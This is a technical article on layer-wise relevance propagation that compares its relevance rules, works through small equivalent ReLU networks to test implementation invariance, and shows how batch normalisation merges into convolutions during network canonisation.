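# Implementation invariance in layer-wise relevance propagation, and how network canonisation changes explanation quality

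## Attribution, relevance rules and the idea of a canonical form

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains single predictions of a neural network. It takes the network's score for an answer and passes it backwards through the layers, by fixed rules, until every input feature holds a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and later authors extended it to question-answering and language models. The backward pass runs through the network's actual layers, so the result depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. Two networks with identical outputs on all inputs can therefore receive different explanations. A common remedy is to canonise the network before applying the rules, which means rewriting it as an equivalent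 network without the components that the rules handle badly.

### One image, one prediction

Samek, Arras and colleagues illustrate LRP in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* with a convolutional network that recognises a rooster in a photograph. The network's lower layers slide small filters over the image. Its last layers are fully connected, so every neuron in them takes input from the whole layer below. The network outputs one score per class. An attribution for the prediction "rooster" gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. Drawn in colour, these scores form a heatmap, and in this example they are highest on the bird's head and comb.

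For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the natural attribution score for feature $i$ is its own term, $w_i x_i$. These scores add up to the output minus the bias $b$, and a negative score marks a feature that is evidence against the class. The weight $w_i$ alone would be a worse choice, since it is the same for every image.

A deep network's output is not directly such a sum, but one could approximate the network near the image with a linear function (a first-order Taylor expansion) and use the terms of that function. Samek and colleagues argue that this works only for mildly nonlinear functions. Near the origin, the product $x \cdot y$ has no useful linear part because the two inputs matter only jointly, and in deep networks the gradients are so erratic that the heatmap becomes noisy. LRP instead splits the output one layer at a time, where each neuron is only a weighted sum followed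 by a simple nonlinearity.

### The backward pass

In the forward pass, neuron $k$ collects the activations $a_j$ of the layer below:

$$z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}, \qquad z_k = \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k, \qquad a_k = \max(0, z_k)$$

The contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ is $z_{jk}$, the activation of neuron $j$ times the weight connecting the two. The last step is the ReLU activation function, which sets negative sums to zero.

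The backward pass begins at the output neuron of the class being explained. This neuron's relevance is its score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Each neuron $k$ then splits its relevance $R_k$ into messages $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ to the neurons below it, and each lower neuron adds up the messages it receives to get its relevance $R_j$. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged. The procedure repeats until the relevance reaches the pixels, and takes about as much computation as one ordinary backward pass.

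Bach and colleagues require that no relevance appear or vanish on the way:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_j R_j = \dots = \sum_{\text{pixels}} R$$

This property, called conservation, constrains the split but does not determine it, and some splits that satisfy it are useless. For example, a linear classifier's output $f(x)$ could be divided in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares would add up correctly, but every feature would get the same sign as the prediction, so none could count as evidence against it. The formula for the split, called the rule, must therefore be chosen on other grounds.

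### The rules

LRP-0, the basic rule, divides relevance in proportion to contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k} R_k$$

For example, a neuron with no bias might have three inputs, all with non-negative activations, that contribute 6, −2 and 2, for a sum of 6. If the neuron's relevance is also 6, LRP-0 assigns relevances of 6, −2 and 2 to the inputs. The input that reduced the sum gets negative relevance, and the other two together get 8, which is more than the neuron's own relevance.

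The z-plus rule shares relevance among positive contributions only. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, write it as

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}^+}{z_k^+} R_k, \qquad z_k^+ = \sum_i z_{ik}^+ + b_k^+$$

where the superscript on a single term means "the positive part, otherwise zero". (Note that $z_k^+$ sums the positive parts; it is not the positive part of the sum.) In the example $z_k^+$ is 8, so the first input receives 6/8 of the relevance, which is 4.5, the third receives 1.5, and the second receives nothing.

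Three further rules are variations on these two. The epsilon rule adds a small stabiliser to the denominator of LRP-0:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k$$

Under LRP-0, the shares can grow without limit as the sum $z_k$ approaches zero. The stabiliser prevents this but absorbs some relevance, so conservation holds only approximately. Arras and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

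The gamma rule keeps negative contributions but gives extra weight to positive ones:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+) + b_k + \gamma b_k^+} R_k$$

At $\gamma = 0$, the LRP-$\gamma$ rule is LRP-0. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the rule approaches the z-plus rule, provided the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

The alpha-beta rule splits the positive and the negative contributions separately and then combines them:

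$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha \frac{z_{jk}^+}{z_k^+} - \beta \frac{z_{jk}^-}{z_k^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the alpha-beta rule is the z-plus rule, which is therefore also called alpha1-beta0. Applying it in every layer gives the same result as Excitation Backprop, which other researchers derived from a probabilistic argument.

On the example neuron the rules give the following shares:

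| Rule | Contribution 6 | Contribution −2 | Contribution 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Epsilon, with a large $\varepsilon = 1$ | 5.14 | −1.71 | 1.71 | 5.14 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 5.14 | −0.86 | 1.71 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | 9 | −6 | 3 | 6 |
| z-plus | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |

In the alpha-beta row, $\beta = 1$, so the negative contributions together receive minus the neuron's full relevance, however small they are. Only one input contributes negatively here, so it gets −6, three times its share under LRP-0.

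### Biases, and conventions that differ

If the same neuron has a bias of 2, its sum becomes 8, and we assume its relevance is also 8. With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 still assigns 6, −2 and 2 to the inputs. These add up to 6, and the remaining 2 stays with the bias. Bach and colleagues show that, in general, the inputs together receive $R_k (1 - b_k / z_k)$, and add that the remainder can be spread over the inputs if necessary. Under the z-plus rule, the denominator becomes 10 and the inputs receive 4.8, 0 and 1.6. A negative bias would not affect the z-plus shares, since the rule uses only the bias's positive part.

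Authors disagree about whether the bias belongs there. Samek and colleagues include it as an extra input whose activation is always 1, while *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) includes it only in that term. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) and *EVO-LRP* (2025) sum over the inputs alone. Without the bias, LRP-0 would assign 8, −2.67 and 2.67 in the example, and conservation would be exact. The choice matters for canonisation because merging batch normalisation into another layer changes both the weights and the biases.

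Papers differ on the sign of beta. The formula above follows Samek and colleagues. Bach and colleagues, Kohlbrenner and colleagues and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) all require $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and add the two parts of the formula. Thus $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ in the first convention is the same rule as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in the second. The two conventions coincide for alpha1-beta0.

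### Composites

Early applications of LRP used one rule throughout the network. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show the problems with this using VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional classifier, and an image of a cat and a dog. Applying LRP-0 in every layer produces a noisy heatmap. Applying the alpha-beta rule in every layer produces a clean one, but it marks much the same areas whether the target class is "tiger cat" or "Bernese mountain dog". Using different rules in different layers avoids both problems. This approach applies epsilon or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers near the output, alpha-beta in the convolutional layers, and often a special rule at the input.

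Such an assignment of rules to layer types or positions is called a composite. The best choice depends on the domain. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that epsilon works well for language, whereas alpha-beta and gamma suit the convolutional layers of vision models better. It also notes that alpha1-beta0 has the practical advantage of leaving no parameter to tune.

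Most of the measurements of canonisation in image models come from Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They compared explanations with and without it for four families of image classifiers and one question-answering model, using these assignments:

| Name | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
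| Excitation Backprop | z-plus | z-plus |
| EpsilonPlus | z-plus | epsilon |
| Alpha2-Beta1 | alpha-beta, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | epsilon |
| LRP-Custom | box rule in the first, z-plus in the others | z-plus |

The box rule applies to pixels, whose lowest and highest possible values are known. For a positive weight, it uses the pixel's distance above the lowest value, and for a negative weight, its distance below the highest, so every contribution is non-negative.

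### Implementation invariance and canonisation

Implementation invariance requires networks with equal outputs on all inputs to receive equal attributions. The reasoning is that an explanation should concern the function a network computes, and two such networks compute the same function.

Some methods satisfy implementation invariance automatically. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs around the given input. SHAP uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a payoff among players in game theory, and also needs only the outputs for chosen inputs. Equivalent networks give the same output for every input, so each method explains them identically, provided any sampling uses the same samples. Gradients are also invariant, because a function's values around a point determine its gradient there. So are methods built from the gradient of the whole function, such as Integrated Gradients,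 which accumulates it along a path from a reference image to the input. LRP is not guaranteed to be invariant, because its formulas contain the weights $w_{jk}$ and the intermediate activations $a_j$, and equivalent networks may differ in both.

How far LRP violates implementation invariance depends on the rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that applying LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. This equivalence is exact when the denominator includes the biases, and LRP is then as invariant as the gradient. The z-plus rule has no such equivalent. Pahde and colleagues say that rule-based methods violate implementation invariance, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that LRP satisfies it for standard rules on specific architecture families. The second claim is too broad if "standard" includes z-plus.

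Canonisation replaces a network $f$ with a canonical form $g$, a network that satisfies $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ but lacks the components that the relevance rules handle badly. It usually removes batch normalisation (BN), a layer that normalises each channel. After training, BN acts as a fixed scaling and shift, which a neighbouring linear layer can absorb. Because the predictions stay the same, any change in the heatmap comes from the rewriting alone.

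### Scores for explanation quality

Pahde and colleagues computed six scores covering five aspects of quality to decide whether the heatmap had improved. They first divided each heatmap by the square root of its second moment to put heatmaps of different magnitudes on a common scale.

**Faithfulness** is how well an attribution picks out the features whose removal changes the model's output. Region perturbation tests it by replacing regions of the image in order of relevance, highest first, here with a blurred version, and recording the class score after each step. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) condenses the record into one number:

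$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps and $L$ is the number of steps. If the score starts at 10 and falls to 6, 3 and 2, the AOPC is 4.75. If another heatmap's ordering makes the score fall to 9, 7 and 2, the AOPC is 3, even though the final score is the same. A higher AOPC is better, and the reported figure is an average over images.

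**Localisation** is how much of the attribution falls on the annotated object. Arras and colleagues defined both localisation scores for heatmaps with a single non-negative value per pixel, so the relevances of the three colour channels must be pooled first. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the $K$ most relevant pixels that lie inside the object's mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the relevance inside the mask divided by the relevance of the whole image. If the mask covers 100 pixels, and contains 70 of the 100 most relevant pixels and 85% of all relevance, the rank accuracy is 0.70 and the mass accuracy is 0.85. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A few extreme values outside the object can greatly lower the mass score but barely change the rank score. For ordinary photographs, a bounding box is used as the mask, so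 it also contains some background.

**Complexity** concerns how concise the explanation is. Pahde and colleagues measure it by sparseness, the Gini index of the attribution scores, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if one pixel has all the attribution. Higher is better. The label is slightly misleading because a high value in the complexity column means a simpler heatmap.

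**Robustness** is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Average sensitivity applies small random perturbations to the image, recomputes the explanation for each, and averages the size of the change, so lower values are better. Maximum sensitivity is stricter because it takes the largest change instead of the average.

The random logit test, listed under **randomisation**, compares the explanation for one class with that for another class chosen at random (a logit is a class score before the softmax). Pahde and colleagues introduce the result as a distance between the two heatmaps, but they count low values as better and read a rise as weaker dependence on the class, which makes sense only if the number is a similarity. If it is, a score of 1 means that the explanation is the same whichever class is being explained.

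## Two small networks that compute the same function

The best-known evidence that LRP violates implementation invariance is a pair of networks small enough to work through by hand. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used the pair in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* against both LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method that explains the difference between a network's output and its output on a reference input. The example shows that DeepLIFT's original rule violates implementation invariance, but whether it shows the same for LRP depends on how biases are treated.

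### The argument for the axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues describe attribution as assigning credit or blame for the output to the input features. They derive implementation invariance from this description because it does not mention the implementation.

They also give a practical reason. A network may have more parameters than its function requires, so two different sets of parameter values can produce the same function. Training may end at either set, depending for instance on the initial values, and they consider it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which set it reaches.

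Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because, they report, every empirical test they could think of mixed up artefacts of the perturbation, faults of the model and faults of the attribution method. For example, if deleting the highest-scoring pixels lowers the class score, those pixels may have mattered, or the damaged image may be unlike anything the network saw in training. A counterexample avoids this problem because it requires only two networks that compute the same function but receive different attributions.

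### The pair

The two networks are

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ have the same architecture, with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and a ReLU output, and the same weights. They differ only in the position of a bias of −1, which is on the output neuron in $f$ and on the first hidden neuron in $g$.

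The two functions agree everywhere. If $x_1 \geq 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, so the two output neurons have the same sum. If $x_1 < 1$, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ is negative and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ is zero. Subtracting $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is never negative, cannot make either positive, so both networks output 0.

At the input $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, the hidden activations in $f$ are 3 and 1, and the output is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. In $g$ the hidden activations are 2 and 1, and the output is $2 - 1 = 1$. For this input *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports LRP attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in $f$, but 2 and −1 in $g$.

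LRP-0 reproduces these numbers if its denominators exclude the bias. In $f$, the output neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so the hidden neurons get relevances of 3/2 and −1/2. Each hidden neuron has a single input, which takes all of its relevance. In $g$, the contributions to the output neuron are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the hidden neurons get relevances of 2 and −1 and again pass all of it to their inputs.

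Including the bias in the denominator makes the two explanations agree. In $f$, the denominator at the output neuron becomes $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, so the hidden neurons receive 3 and −1, and so do the inputs. In $g$, the output neuron has no bias and still assigns 2 and −1 to the hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron has a bias, and $x_1$ contributes 3 to its sum of 2, so $x_1$ receives $\tfrac{3}{2} \cdot 2 = 3$. Both networks therefore give $(3, -1)$, and the bias receives the remaining −1 in each.

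There is also the option, which Bach and colleagues mention, of spreading the bias's share over the inputs of its neuron. If the shares are equal, this restores exact conservation, but the two networks disagree again:

| Method | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT (original rule), from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, no bias in the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
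| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias share spread evenly over inputs | (2.5, −1.5) | (2, −1) |
| z-plus | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The counterexample is therefore valid against only some versions of LRP-0. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, among others, use the vulnerable version, which omits the bias from the rules. Later work tends to repeat the verdict without the qualification. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), for example, cites the 2017 paper for showing that LRP does not satisfy implementation invariance. That is true of LRP as a family of rules, but the z-plus rule, which is the one with the real problem, happens to treat this pair of networks identically.

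### LRP-0 is gradient times input

The networks' shared gradient explains the agreement on $(3, -1)$. Near the point $(3, 1)$, both networks compute $x_1 - x_2 - 1$, whose gradient is $(1, -1)$. Multiplying this gradient by the input, feature by feature, gives $(3, -1)$.

The same holds in any ReLU network, and the proof is a short application of the chain rule. Let $F$ be the score being explained. The claim is that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation:

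$$R_k = a_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}$$

At the output this is true by definition, because the output neuron's relevance is its own value and its derivative with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose the claim holds for all neurons $k$ in one layer. Putting it into LRP-0 gives, for a neuron $j$ in the layer below,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{a_k}{z_k}\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_k}$$

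For a ReLU, the ratio $a_k / z_k$ is 1 if $z_k$ is positive and 0 if it is negative, which is the derivative of the ReLU. The last sum therefore equals $\partial F / \partial a_j$ by the chain rule, so the claim also holds for neuron $j$. Repeating this step down to the input gives $R_i = x_i\, \partial F / \partial x_i$.

Equivalent networks have the same gradient, so LRP-0 assigns them the same attributions. (The exceptions are inputs at which some neuron's sum is exactly zero. There the ReLU has no derivative and LRP-0 divides by zero.)

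The bias matters at only one step of the proof. The ratio $a_k / z_k$ is 0 or 1 only if $z_k$ is the full sum that entered the ReLU. If the denominator omits the bias, an active neuron multiplies the relevance by

$$\frac{z_k}{z_k - b_k}$$

instead of 1. In $f$ this factor is 1/2, and since it arises at the output neuron, it halves the attributions of both inputs. In $g$ it is 2/3 and arises at the first hidden neuron, so it reduces $x_1$ from 3 to 2 and leaves $x_2$ alone. The attributions differ because the same bias distorts different parts of the two networks.

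*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves the general version. For an arbitrary activation function $\phi$, the epsilon rule is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which $\phi(z)/z$ replaces the derivative $\phi'(z)$ at every neuron. For ReLUs the two expressions are equal, which gives the result above. Ancona and colleagues credit two papers from 2016 with earlier proofs of this result. Their own proof keeps the bias in the denominator and assumes that $\varepsilon$ is small enough to neglect. If $\varepsilon$ is not negligible, each active neuron multiplies the relevance by $z_k / (z_k + \varepsilon)$, and the match with the gradient is only approximate.

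Being equivalent to gradient times input also has a drawback. Sundararajan and colleagues propose a second axiom, sensitivity, which says that if an input differs from the reference in one feature and the outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They show that gradients violate it for the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets zero attribution, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

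DeepLIFT avoids this problem and assigns $x$ the full 1, but LRP-0 assigns it zero, although the paper presents both LRP and DeepLIFT as avoiding the problem. The hidden neuron is inactive at $x = 2$, so all the relevance stays with the output neuron's bias.

Neither the conflict between conventions nor this failure arises if the network itself has no biases. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) uses the fact that scaling the input of such a ReLU network by a positive number scales its output by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the straight line from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along this line, so with a zero reference it gives the same result as gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that, in these networks, DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives the same result as LRP.

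All four methods therefore agree once the biases are removed. Hesse and colleagues found that networks built without biases lost surprisingly little accuracy. Leaving out biases is a way to design networks that are easier to explain, but it cannot provide a canonical form for a trained network, because removing that network's biases changes the function it computes.

### Why DeepLIFT's original rule fails

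DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on the reference, and records how far each neuron's sum and activation move between the two. In its original form, the Rescale rule, which is the one that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the backward pass then uses the average slope

$$\frac{a_k - \bar{a}_k}{z_k - \bar{z}_k}$$

in place of the ReLU's derivative, where the bars mark the values on the reference input.

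With $(0, 0)$ as the reference, the output neuron's sum in $f$ moves from −1 to 1 and its activation from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1/2. All other slopes are 1, so the attributions are $3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$ and $-1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.5$. In $g$, the first hidden neuron's sum moves from −1 to 2 and its activation from 0 to 2, so its slope is 2/3. The attributions are $3 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$ and −1.

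These are the factors that LRP-0 produces when it ignores biases, because every hidden activation is zero on this reference input. Each neuron's reference sum is therefore its bias, and $z_k - \bar{z}_k$ is $z_k - b_k$. LRP can put the bias back into the denominator, but in the Rescale rule the bias cancels in the subtraction, so no bias convention would make the two networks' attributions match. RevealCancel, a later DeepLIFT rule, handles positive and negative changes separately and assigns 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

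Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule. If $g$ is the input of any system, $f$ is its output and $h$ is an intermediate step, then $\partial f / \partial g = \partial f / \partial h \cdot \partial h / \partial g$, whatever $h$ is. They state that this does not hold in general for "discrete gradients" (ratios of finite differences), so the ratio for the whole system need not equal the product of the ratios for its two steps.

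This is wrong for a simple chain, because the change in $h$ cancels from the product and leaves the overall ratio. The failure requires a neuron with several inputs, because such a neuron applies a single average slope to all of them. In $f$, the slope of 1/2 reduces the attributions of both inputs, while in $g$ the corresponding slope applies only to $x_1$.

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem because it averages the gradient of the whole function. Along the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, the output is zero for the first half and then equals $x_1 - x_2 - 1$. The average gradient is therefore $(0.5, -0.5)$ in both networks, and multiplying it by the input gives $(1.5, -0.5)$.

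The practical effect of the Rescale rule's violation is less clear. Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on digit, photograph and movie-review classifiers by removing random subsets of features and correlating the change in the output with the removed features' total attribution. DeepLIFT's results were very close to those of Integrated Gradients, except in a recurrent network that multiplies activations with each other. Integrated Gradients is invariant, so DeepLIFT's dependence on the implementation was probably small in the other networks. This evidence is indirect, however, and they did not compare equivalent networks.

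### Rewrites that leave the relevance unchanged

Some changes to a network leave its explanations unchanged under nearly all LRP rules. The simplest is to permute the neurons of a layer along with their weights. Every rule sums over neurons, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum.

Another harmless change uses the fact that $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. One can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by $c$, and divide its outgoing weights by $c$, without changing the network's function. The neuron's activation becomes $c$ times as large, but its contributions to the next layer stay the same, so the neuron receives the same relevance as before. On the incoming side, every contribution and the sum grow by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio:

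$$\frac{c\,z_{jk}}{c\,z_k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}$$

This works for LRP-0, gamma, alpha-beta and z-plus because they all divide contributions by sums of contributions. It works whether or not the sums include the bias.

The epsilon rule is the exception, since a fixed $\varepsilon$ does not grow with the weights. The share becomes

$$\frac{c\,z_{jk}}{c\,z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + (\varepsilon / c)\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}$$

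so the rescaling has the same effect as replacing $\varepsilon$ by $\varepsilon / c$ at this neuron. Take the neuron from the previous section with contributions of 6, −2 and 2 and a relevance of 6. With $\varepsilon = 1$, its first input receives 5.14. With $c = 10$ the same input receives 5.90, and with $c = 0.1$ it receives only 2.25. At the usual small values of $\varepsilon$, the effect is negligible unless a neuron's sum is itself close to zero.

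These two rewrites cover the most familiar ways that training can produce different parameters for the same function. In these cases, the practical concern raised by Sundararajan and colleagues does not apply to most forms of LRP.

A related question is what happens to attributions when weights grow without compensation elsewhere, which changes the function. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derive limits on how large attributions can become. They assume that batch normalisation is already merged into neighbouring layers, and they start the backward pass with a total relevance of 1 instead of the class score.

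Under the z-plus rule, each neuron splits its relevance into non-negative shares that sum to 1, so every attribution lies between 0 and 1 whatever the weights are. For the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$ and $\beta > 0$, attributions in a network with $n$ layers span a range of at most

$$2^{n-1}(1 + 2\beta)(1 + \beta)^{n-1}$$

which is again independent of the weights. The corresponding limit for the gradient is proportional to the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. The gamma rule falls in between. Its limit contains no weights, but it applies only if $\gamma$ is large enough relative to the negative contributions in the network, so Binder and colleagues describe it as not fully independent of them.

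This guarantee is strong for z-plus but has little practical use for larger $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and 50 layers, the limit is about $10^{30}$.

Binder and colleagues also tested how quickly attributions converge when averaged over many altered copies of an image. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they computed two averages from separate sets of copies and measured the distance between them. In ResNet-50, with 25 noisy copies per average, the median distance was 447 times as large for the squared gradient as for z-plus. After they scaled the averages to equal length, the ratio was 2.2, and for the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 1$ it was 1.0. Most of the original difference was therefore in overall magnitude, which does not show in a heatmap.

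Insensitivity to the size of the weights is a weaker property than implementation invariance. Two equivalent networks can both have attributions between 0 and 1 and still differ in which feature the attributions mark as important.

### Where the dependence remains

The z-plus rule does distinguish between equivalent networks if one of them contains contributions that cancel. Consider

$$u(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

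$$v(x_1, x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

The network $v$ has two identical hidden neurons for $x_2$, with outgoing weights of 3 and −2. Together they do the work of the single neuron in $u$, whose weight is 1. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ both networks output 3, and the rules give:

| Rule | $u$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |
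| z-plus | (2, 1) | (1.2, 1.8) |

LRP-0 gives the two copies relevances of 3 and −2, which add up to 1 again at the input. The z-plus rule drops the −2 and counts the 3 in full, so $x_2$ receives more relevance than $x_1$. The gamma rule gives results between those of the other two rules.

The discrepancy can be much larger. If the outgoing weights are $1 + t$ and $-t$, the network computes the same function for every $t$, but the z-plus rule gives $x_2$ a share of $(1 + t)/(3 + t)$. As $t$ grows from 0, this share rises from one third towards 1.

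If we add a third hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of zero to $u$, the two networks have the same architecture. The worry about training ending at one of two equivalent parameter settings therefore applies to z-plus. Training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates, but neurons that respond to similar patterns and have opposing outgoing weights should have a similar effect.

Other activation functions make even LRP-0 depend on the implementation. The proof above requires $\phi(z)/z$ to equal the derivative, which fails for the sigmoid. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so as $z$ approaches zero, $\phi(z)/z$ grows without limit in magnitude, while the derivative approaches 0.25.

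The sigmoid can also be written as $\sigma(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(z/2)$, which gives another pair of equivalent networks. Let $z = x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = -0.2$. LRP-0 with biases in the denominator assigns 1.57 to $x_1$ and −1.05 to $x_2$ in the sigmoid version, but 0.075 and −0.050 in the tanh version, where the output bias absorbs the constant ½. Gradient times input gives 0.075 and −0.050 for both versions.

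Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule failed to give meaningful heatmaps for digit classifiers with sigmoid or softplus activations, concentrating the attribution on a few features. Softplus is a smoothed ReLU that, like sigmoid, is non-zero at zero. They suspect that the unbounded ratio causes the failure. With tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, so it stays bounded, but it still differs from the derivative.

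Multiplying two computed quantities, as transformers do in their attention layers, is another source of dependence on the implementation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, 2025) proves that the rules for such products in AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, violate implementation invariance.

The dependence on implementation that matters most for canonisation arises when one linear layer follows another with no activation function between them. Suppose the first layer computes $m_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $m_2 = x_2$, and the second adds them, so the output is $x_1$. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, the z-plus rule first assigns relevances of 2 to $m_1$ and 1 to $m_2$. The 2 goes entirely to $x_1$, since $x_2$ contributes negatively to $m_1$, and the 1 goes to $x_2$. So $x_2$ receives a third of the relevance even though it has no influence on the output. Multiplying the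 two layers into one before applying the rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 3 and $x_2$ a relevance of 0. LRP-0 gives 3 and 0 in both cases.

Biases in consecutive linear layers cause a similar discrepancy. A layer that adds 2 followed by a layer that subtracts 1 is equivalent to one layer that adds 1, so both networks output 4 for $x = 3$. In the single layer, the z-plus rule assigns $x$ a relevance of 3 and the bias 1. In the two-layer version, the rule assigns no relevance to the −1, so all 4 units reach the first layer. The rule then divides them 3 to 2 between $x$ and the +2 bias, giving $x$ only 2.4. A convolution followed by batch normalisation is also two consecutive linear layers, and the normalisation applies both a scaling and a shift.

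## Batch normalisation after a convolution: VGG and ResNet

In image classifiers, consecutive linear layers most often arise where BN directly follows a convolution. In the variant of VGG-16 with BN, each of the 13 convolutional layers is followed by a BN layer and then a ReLU. In ResNets, where each block adds its input to its output, BN also directly follows every convolution. One can therefore merge every BN layer in both families into the convolution before it.

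### The merged weights and bias

During training, BN subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation. After training it uses a fixed mean $\mu_k$ and a fixed variance $v_k$ for each channel $k$, both of them running averages from the training phase. It then multiplies by a learned factor $g_k$ and adds a learned offset $h_k$. (The usual letters for these are gamma and beta, which already name LRP rules here.) If the convolution outputs $z_k$, BN computes

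$$\mathrm{BN}(z_k) = g_k \frac{z_k - \mu_k}{\sqrt{v_k + \delta}} + h_k$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Everything except $z_k$ is constant, so this is a scaling followed by a shift:

$$\mathrm{BN}(z_k) = s_k z_k + t_k, \qquad s_k = \frac{g_k}{\sqrt{v_k + \delta}}, \qquad t_k = h_k - s_k \mu_k$$

Substituting the convolution's weighted sum for $z_k$ gives

$$\mathrm{BN}(z_k) = \sum_j a_j \, (s_k w_{jk}) + (s_k b_k + t_k)$$

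This is a single linear layer with the weights and bias

$$w'_{jk} = s_k w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = s_k b_k + t_k$$

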